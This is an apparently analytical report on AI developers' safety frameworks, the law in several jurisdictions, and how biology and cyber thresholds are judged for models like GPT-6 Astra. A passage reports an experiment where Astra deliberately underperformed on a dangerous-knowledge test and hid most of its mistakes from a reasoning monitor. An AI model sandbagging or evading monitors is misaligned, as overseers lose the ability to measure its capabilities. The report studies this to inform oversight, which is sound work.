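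The pause commitment always had an exception. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made it much broader by letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI says that many readers took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

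The table compares the duties that matter for biology before the rewrite with those in force since July 2026.

| Situation | Before the rewrite | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better |
| A model reaches the higher biology threshold | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 required, though largely undefined | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers. Stronger security is only a recommendation to the industry |
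| The necessary safeguards aren't ready | Implied duty to pause | No duty to pause on account of biology alone |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own and press for regulation | Anthropic must explain the comparison. The board and the Trust must approve if it plays a major role |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead | Same implied duty to pause as for any model | Anthropic promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |

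Two if-then duties specific to biology therefore remain. Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards for models that can help with known weapons, and extend them for models that can help with new ones. The existing safeguards are already in use, so another model crossing the lower threshold changes little. Crossing the higher threshold still requires something new, but less than before. Anthropic now recommends that all developers have security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally.

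Anthropic kept only a narrow duty to delay, which applies to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, regardless of its biology capabilities. If Anthropic built a model that could stand in for a world-leading weapons scientist but did not speed up AI research enough to cross that threshold, the policy wouldn't oblige it to wait. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, which is an intention rather than a commitment. GovAI adds that it's unclear whether the company would pause even if it couldn't meet the duties it kept.

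#### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all of them do. If one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

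The company also found that reaching a threshold didn't give it the evidence it had hoped to use to persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, Anthropic entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave others little reason to follow. Meanwhile, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the measures required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to carry out alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the strictest level on RAND's security scale is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

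According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause. That is a good argument for separating the declaration from its consequences. It also suggests a way to test the new policy. If Anthropic now finds it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, the public should see more such admissions.

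#### What it offered in return

The rewrite added two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's goals for safeguards, security, alignment and policy, with target dates. Anthropic promises to keep a roadmap and report on its progress, but it does not promise to reach the goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

One of the goals was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and completed the goal on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. That counts in favour of the new approach, even though Anthropic both set the goal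 and judged whether it had met it.

The other addition is the Risk Report. Unlike a system card, it must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It also covers some models that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including to its threshold for novel biological weapons. This section makes policy changes harder to miss.

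#### What the critics object to

The blogger thezvi's main objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is about trust. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments in future. In a second post under the same main title, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time and most of its standards come down to making a "strong argument". He also points out that Anthropic's recommendations describe what the company itself thinks it would take to keep the world safe, so if it does less than it recommends, it isn't doing enough by its own account.

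GovAI was critical at first but became more favourable. It thought that ending the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and it worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return. It also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of investment in its safety goals. But GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and it preferred an honest policy to one the company would have dropped when it mattered.

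The new policy requires a report every three to six months, approved by two named officers. That is a commitment in the ordinary sense, and anyone can see whether the report appears, so calling the policy a plan goes a little too far. But thezvi is right about the part that matters most for biology. Under the old policy, readers could have objected if Anthropic released a model that crossed the higher threshold without stronger security. Now they can object only if the company lets its existing protections slip or fails to extend them.

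#### The trigger for delay

The narrow duty to delay may already matter. According to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that draws on Gizmodo, Anthropic warned in a stock market filing on November 2, 2026, that it might be approaching its threshold for automated AI research. In the November 10 version, it said the threshold should be considered met.

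This makes the "highly capable" clauses relevant, but they have further conditions. Anthropic has to delay for safety only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither will be easy to obtain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The duty to have an outside reviewer is more likely to apply. It applies only if the model is highly capable and the public Risk Report is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher couldn't properly assess its conclusions.

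METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned when the company reached this point. It had access to an unpublished version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a developer's duties start only once it decides that a threshold has been crossed, even an honest disagreement over timing can delay them by months.

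At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by about six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described the postponement as a proactive step and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The delay suggests that GovAI's doubts about whether Anthropic would ever pause were too strong, but the pause was voluntary, so Anthropic can also end it when it chooses.

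### The law in December 2026

#### California

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

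The legislature set no capability threshold and doesn't require companies to give a number, so a threshold described as "meaningful" assistance probably satisfies the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people. The law could therefore cover a risk that is too small for a company's framework. Anthropic notes this kind of mismatch in its policy and handles the legal definitions in separate documents.

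The duty to comply lets the state enforce the promises in a company's framework. However, the company can still amend the framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If a company lowered its standard in March and released a model in May that met only the new standard, it would probably have complied, provided it had published the change.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, about how the company manages that risk, and about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announces that a model is below its biology threshold. The statement might well be misleading if the company left out strong contrary evidence from its staff. If its experts disagreed and the company chose a defensible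 side, the exemption would probably protect it even if the conclusion turned out to be wrong. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

Whether a promise is enforceable can depend on which document a company designates as its framework under the law. OpenAI bases its compliance on its *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as GovAI notes, so a promise that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* may not be enforceable as part of the framework. The ban on misleading statements, however, covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it.

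An early dispute shows how much a developer's obligations can depend on wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI denied any violation, saying those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The table in OpenAI's framework can be read either way. A biology threshold that uses words like "meaningful" or "enables" would leave a company at least as much room to argue.

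#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer can have violated it yet. It will require large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds, comply with it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about it. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's framework contained. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. Neither state's law now makes releasing a dangerous model a violation in itself.

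#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific ways to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

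Signatories to the chapter commit to more than California requires. They agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached, and to go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable under their own criteria. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" isn't measurable on its face, so a signatory that relies on such a phrase would have to explain to the EU's AI Office how it measures that assistance. The public may never see the explanation, because signatories give the full framework to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

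A company that departs from the Code may still be able to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. If it breaks the Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the Californian maximum for one violation.

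The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state's law gives officials. Mathur reports that Amodei wants American regulators to be able to block releases, and even training, when they find the risk unacceptable. For now, the federal government has an agreement in which several leading companies promised President Trump that they would police themselves, Scripps News reports.

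The public record of enforcement is limited. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers only since August 2, 2026, and California's law is less than a year old. The lack of major cases therefore doesn't show that companies are complying or that regulators won't act.

### How strong each clause is

The first three rows of the table group the companies' main clauses by their wording. The last row lists the duties that the law adds.

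| Strength | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Meet the recommended security level. Tell governments about unmitigated risks | Follow its recommendations to the industry. Reach its roadmap goals. Consider pausing |
| Public promise | Halt development at Critical. Meet the conditions for responding to a rival. Publish results and safeguards | Review the framework at least once a year | Maintain ASL-3 protections and extend them for novel weapons. Delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead |
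| Promise with a named procedure | Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards before a High model's release, and leadership decides | Internal review, with a safety case at the critical level, before external release | Regular Risk Reports. Board and Trust approval when rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed. Outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |
| Legal duty | Publish and follow a framework and avoid misleading statements in California. Assess and reduce systemic risk in the EU | The same | The same |

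Google's review barely qualifies as a named procedure because the framework doesn't identify the body that carries it out. An outsider could establish that a review took place but not who was responsible for it. OpenAI's halt at Critical would have serious consequences, but it ranks lower because OpenAI doesn't specifically assign anyone to confirm that work has stopped.

In California, a clause from the first three rows can also become part of a legal duty if it appears in the framework the company publishes under SB 53. This makes a large difference to a promise, such as OpenAI's to have safeguards ready before releasing a High model, but almost no difference to a statement of intention. If Google put its aim to inform governments into its Californian framework and then told them nothing, the Attorney General would have to prove that Google had never had that aim.

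## "Reached", "treated as reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

A developer's duties start with its verdict on a model, and verdicts that sound alike can mean different things. Suppose a company is testing a model named Plover. If the company says Plover has reached the biology threshold, it is making a claim about Plover. If it says it can't rule this out, it is making a claim about its own evidence, and that claim could be true even if Plover hasn't reached the threshold. If it says it is treating Plover as though it had reached the threshold, it is only describing what it will do.

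| Verdict | What the developer asserts | What would refute it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reached | The model lacks the capability | A demonstration of the capability, perhaps after better prompting | No new safeguards |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence doesn't show that the capability is absent | Proof of absence that the developer already had | Whatever the developer's rule for doubt requires |
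| Treated as reached | The developer is applying the threshold's safeguards | Safeguards that are missing or weaker than promised | The safeguards, for as long as the developer keeps to its decision |
| Reached | The model has the capability | Good evidence that the people in question do no better with the model | The safeguards the framework requires |

Doubt and precaution usually occur together, because companies take precautions when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. But a company can also be unsure and do nothing, or put strong safeguards on a model it considers harmless, just to practise.

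OpenAI's framework has no precautionary verdict. The Safety Advisory Group can decide that a threshold has or hasn't been reached, or ask for more research, but OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the research is still inconclusive when the release date arrives. In biology, OpenAI has responded to this uncertainty with caution, but the framework has no conditions for ending a precautionary verdict because it doesn't include one.

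### Two lines and the zone between them

The evidence about a model can fall anywhere between certainty that it lacks the capability and certainty that it has it. If a company sets one cutoff in that range, it has to give every model a yes or a no, however noisy the tests. If it sets two, it can rule the capability out below the lower cutoff, rule it in above the upper one, and say that it doesn't know about models in between. It then needs a rule for how to treat those models.

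The rule can treat doubt as absence, so that only proof of danger brings in safeguards, or as presence, so that only proof of safety keeps them away. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated doubt as presence. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, the company had to:

- map the most likely and most serious ways an attacker could use the model, and argue that it hadn't missed a major one;
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that flaws in the tests didn't explain the result;
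- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help, even from a version without safety training;
- forecast informally how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it would "act as though" the model had passed the threshold. It would apply the stricter safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level up. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might do this for "a substantial period" with models it couldn't clear, even if they weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

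Ruling out a capability is harder than confirming it. One convincing demonstration can establish that a model has the capability, but ruling it out requires every plausible method of eliciting it to fail, including methods nobody has tried.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which staff told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it hides its abilities on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. This weakens low scores as evidence far more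 than high ones, because it is easier for a model to fail on purpose than to score well without the knowledge.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to face this problem in public. It released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under its ordinary protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), after finding the model sufficiently far below the biology threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the tests, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch to put the stricter ASL-3 protections on its next top model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to get practice in running them.

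That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes how staff tested versions from throughout training and compiled all the scores into a report for the company's leaders.

The results were mixed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided in advance that it considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times and expected significant additional risk from 5 times.

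Opus 4 was therefore below the lower line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the capability. This was sensible, because both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those ranges, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, so the trial could hardly place the model on the scale. But every participant made critical errors, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that the plans were 63% of the way to working.

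Anthropic also had Opus 4 work through two long virology tasks, with thresholds at 50% and 80%. It scored 83% on one, above the upper threshold, and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

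Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in lines, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the rule-in line and released it under ASL-2. The other evidence was reassuring, since uplift was only 1.70 times and specialists saw no significant increase in harm. The ASL-2 decision may well have been right, but scoring below the rule-in line doesn't support it, because the policy requires proof that the capability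 is absent.

#### Whether Anthropic had a choice

In its announcement, Anthropic called the decision proactive and wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But the policy also required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 once it couldn't rule the capability out. The decision was proactive in that Anthropic made it before the results were in, but those results then made ASL-3 mandatory.

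A company that adopts protections only for practice can drop them when it likes. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust its protections if it concluded that Opus 4 hadn't passed the threshold, but its policy at the time would have required a full demonstration that the model was below it. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections, so showing that one old model was below the threshold would no longer be enough to remove them.

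### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and write research reports. The company treated the launch as High capability in biology, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

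None of the tests showed a dramatic jump. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. It had the best score of any model tested on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but that was below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio gave it ten questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

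OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. In their view, less experienced people would still need practical skills and critical judgment, and the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The clearest evidence of uplift therefore concerned people with more experience than the High threshold requires, though the specialists also worried about resourceful, persistent novices.

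OpenAI reasoned mainly from the trend. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that several recent improvements could together bring a model across the threshold, even though each might look minor. That is a good reason not to wait for a dramatic result, which may never come. But the argument can't be used to tell which model crosses the threshold, because it would have applied almost as well to the agent's predecessors, which OpenAI hadn't classified as High, and it will apply to every later model. Refuting it would require showing that all the improvements since 2021 still add up to very little, and OpenAI had no experiment that measured this.

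The card also words the threshold more narrowly than the framework. The framework covers help that enables novices to create "known biological or chemical threats", whereas the card describes help to create "severe biological harm". A model could help create a minor threat without helping to create severe harm. OpenAI may only have been abbreviating, but its admission about missing evidence applies to the narrower wording, which leaves open what it would have concluded about known threats of any size.

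### Two wordings for GPT-6 Astra

More than a year later, OpenAI gave both kinds of verdict in the GPT-6 Astra card. It opens the Preparedness section by stating that it "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology. A few paragraphs later, it writes only that it is "treating Astra as High" as a precaution, because of the results on three of the four tests.

OpenAI's duties should depend on the word "reaches", because the framework requires safeguards for models that reach High capability and does not mention models that OpenAI only treats as High. If the card contained only the precautionary wording, OpenAI could later argue that the safeguards had been voluntary. That would be hard to argue once OpenAI had announced a determination. The stronger wording is probably deliberate, since OpenAI also determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet the threshold.

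The precautionary passage deserves more weight as evidence about the model. OpenAI says it based its determination on the findings it goes on to describe, and those findings support only precaution. Anyone who cites the card as proof that Astra lets novices make biological weapons claims more than OpenAI's evidence supports.

OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might reverse the verdict, but it doesn't say how large such a study would have to be or how small the uplift would have to be. In a hypothetical study of a harmless task, suppose 20 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 24 out of 100 succeed with it. With groups of that size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 15. OpenAI could correctly report that it had found no clear uplift, and a critic could correctly reply that the study hadn't ruled out a gain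 of 15 points. To narrow the margin of error to 4 points either way, the researchers would need about 800 people in each group.

The count of tests could also change without any new evidence about the model. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests on which Astra passed the mark may be too easy for current models and is considering retiring them. That would leave two tests, with Astra above the mark on one and below it on the other.

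### A cybersecurity verdict in under four weeks

A company can settle such a question quickly when the evidence is easier to get, as OpenAI did for the same model in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met it.

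The company had used the time to gather better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

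These experiments come very close to testing the capability itself. Staff can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, and the attack either works or fails. The High threshold for biology depends on novices, a control group and a guess about what people could have done in 2021, none of which these experiments need, and no company can run the real event as a test. Cybersecurity still required some judgment, because the Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, while OpenAI's public account of the experts' work describes a browser and an operating system.

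OpenAI's doubts about whether Astra had reached the threshold led it to take most of the new precautions before it settled the question. When it announced those doubts in August, it was already tightening security around Astra, monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and pausing internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the following weeks.

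### When precaution is worth the cost

The usual case for precaution comes from decision theory. A developer should act when the probability of harm multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of the safeguards. The probability has two parts, because the model has to have the capability and someone has to use it. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, and *r* the yearly probability that such a model would, without the safeguards, lead to an attack they would have prevented. If *H* is the harm from an attack and *C* the yearly cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them when

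*q* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year in computing, staff and annoyed customers, an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and *r* is 1%. Then *r* × *H* is $1 billion, and the safeguards are worth having if *q* is above 5%, so the company should apply them even if it is 90% sure that the model lacks the capability. Kaplan made the same point when he told Perrigo that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it couldn't rule the risk out.

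The company and its customers pay for the safeguards, but society would bear most of the damage. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, then *H* falls to $10 billion for the company, and the safeguards are worth their cost to it only when *q* is above 50%. This is a good reason to have the company commit to a rule for doubtful cases before it has a particular model to sell.

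A company might never settle the question, possibly because a stronger model would replace the current one before a study had paid for itself. Using the same numbers, suppose that *q* is 30% and a perfect study costs $10 million. If the study finds the capability, the safeguards stay. If it finds that the capability is absent, which has a 70% chance, the company can save $50 million a year. The average saving over a year is therefore $35 million, well above the cost of the study. But if a stronger model replaces this one after two months, the company saves only about $8 million when the capability is absent, or $6 million on average, which is less than the study costs.

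Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has reached a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Meanwhile, new models can arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. By the time a large laboratory study produces results, few people may still use the model it tested.

### Precaution without an end

A developer could therefore make a precautionary determination for every new model and never learn whether any of them had the capability. Nothing that happened outside the laboratory could contradict the developer, because it would be claiming only that "we lack definitive evidence". Governments would have little to act on, as Anthropic found when it could not persuade others because it was uncertain itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes block harmless work, and if the models were never dangerous, this would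 hinder legitimate biologists without making anyone safer.

Safeguards arguably matter more than labels. An attacker has to get past the same classifiers whether OpenAI called the model High or only treated it as High. Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 did not lead it to apply a weaker version of ASL-3. Requiring certainty would probably have made things worse, since both companies could have used the lack of proof as a reason to release their models without the extra protection.

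In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar in kind to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

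On the day of a release, the reply is convincing, because strong safeguards with a vague label are much better than weak safeguards with a clear one. It becomes less convincing over the following months. If a company has never said that its models have the capability, it can present the removal of a safeguard as the end of an experiment, and nobody can point to a finding that it has to overturn. Lifting the safeguards after a good study would be reasonable, but to outsiders it would look much the same as lifting them because they had become expensive, unless the company had said beforehand what result would justify it and when it expected to have that result. OpenAI has named the kind of study for GPT-6 Astra, but not the result or the date.

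## How virology and troubleshooting tests feed the decision

Until OpenAI has the results of such a study, its verdict on GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on four written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI also draws on experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. But it bases the precautionary verdict on Astra passing three of the four tests, so it matters who wrote the questions, where the passing scores came from and how OpenAI marked the answers.

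### The four tests

The virology test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists who had a PhD or were close to finishing one wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. According to SecureBio, the test concentrates on virology methods that have both harmless and harmful uses, and leaves out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

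This marking is harsh, which helps explain why experts do badly. For example, a question might give six possible explanations for why cells have stopped growing. Someone who judges each explanation correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only about 22% of the time, if the judgments are independent. The 36 virologists whom SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%. On the same assumptions, Astra's score means judging each explanation correctly about 91% of the time. The model is clearly better than the virologists, but the marking turns a lead of 13 percentage points per explanation into a lead of 34 points on the test.

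The second test is ProtocolQA, which the research lab FutureHouse wrote as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI used 108 of the questions but asked for short written answers instead, which is harder and closer to what a real user would need. Each question introduces a glaring error into a common published procedure, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. A harmless version might use the school experiment in which pupils extract DNA from strawberries. The instructions call for warm water instead of cold alcohol, no white threads appear, and the model has to work out why. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test for OpenAI, which set its cutoff at 54%.

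OpenAI built the tacit knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, covering all the stages of creating a biological threat. Some have answers that a person could learn only by knowing people in the field or tracking down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. Others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure. Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon has published the questions, so a model shouldn't have seen them in training. The threshold for this test is a score of 80%.

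For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used in their own work. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to significantly change at least several steps. They wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures, in which someone makes a realistic mistake, such as mixing a sample badly, and gets a poor result. Twelve other experts took the resulting 156-question test, and the threshold score is 36.4%.

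Astra passed the TroubleshootingBench line with 48.44% but scored only 41.36% on ProtocolQA. The lower ProtocolQA score is odd because that test has cruder errors and better-known procedures. Experts scored higher on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, as one would expect. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the ProtocolQA answer key accepts only one fix where several would work, or Astra misses crude faults because it looks for subtle ones.

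Other models have had similar trouble. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compared 27 models in 2025 and found that the best models' scores on the original multiple-choice ProtocolQA had more than doubled. But it doesn't list ProtocolQA among the tests on which models had overtaken experts, whereas OpenAI's o3 already scored twice as high as virologists on the VCT questions without images.

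### Experts as a measure of help for novices

The High threshold is about novices, but all four lines are based on experts' performance. OpenAI doesn't explain why it uses the 80th percentile for three of the tests, which is the score that four out of five experts don't exceed. It probably started from its hypothesis that novices mostly lack practical know-how. A beginner whose experiment fails may have nobody to ask, and a model that troubleshoots better than most specialists would be a better adviser than almost anyone they could find. A model could pass a line set at the median with fairly ordinary advice, since half of specialists would pass it too, while a line set at the top score would depend on one person's result.

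That argument supports a high line, but it would support the 70th or the 90th percentile just as well. The choice of percentile makes no difference on the VCT, because GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had already outscored every expert in SecureBio's sample. It does change the result on ProtocolQA, where OpenAI put the median expert at 42% when it released ChatGPT agent. If OpenAI had drawn its line at that score, Astra would have passed all four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

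A model that gives good advice in written tests may be of little use to someone who can't carry out that advice, which is why trials with people matter.

The 80% line for the tacit knowledge set is what OpenAI calls a "consensus expert baseline", not a percentile. OpenAI explains the term in one loosely worded clause, and the most natural reading is that the experts' most common answer to each question was right 80% of the time. The most common answer can be right even when most of the experts are wrong. If ten experts answer a question, for example, four might choose the right option while the other six split evenly among the three wrong ones. A consensus score of 80% may therefore be harder to reach than the best individual's score, and a reader who mistakes it for another 80th percentile will misjudge how well Astra did.

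The groups of experts are also small. If OpenAI had drawn its 12 TroubleshootingBench experts at random from a large population, there would be about a 7% chance that none of them belonged to the top fifth. All their scores would then be below the true 80th percentile, and the line would be too low. With 36 experts, as on the VCT, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. In SecureBio's data for the VCT, the 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% to estimate the 80th percentile. The rounding doesn't change the result, because Astra scored nearly 25 points above the line.

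Also, SecureBio often gives experts a subset of a test's questions, which saves them time but makes their scores less reliable. On World Class Bio, its test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

### How to mark a refusal

OpenAI publishes two scores for each test, one with ordinary marking and one that counts refusals as correct answers. It detects refusals with automated probes. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on ability. The score is an upper bound because the model gets credit for every question it refuses, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

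SecureBio excludes refused questions when it calculates scores. The table gives Astra's score under all three methods. The column that excludes refusals is calculated from the two scores OpenAI published, assuming the adjustment counted each refusal as right instead of wrong.

| Test | Line | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
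| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge set | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |

Counting refusals as correct changes Astra's result from a fail to a pass on only one test, the tacit knowledge set. Astra scores almost 17 points below the passing line under ordinary marking and 10 points above it after the adjustment. This raises the number of tests Astra passes from two to three out of four.

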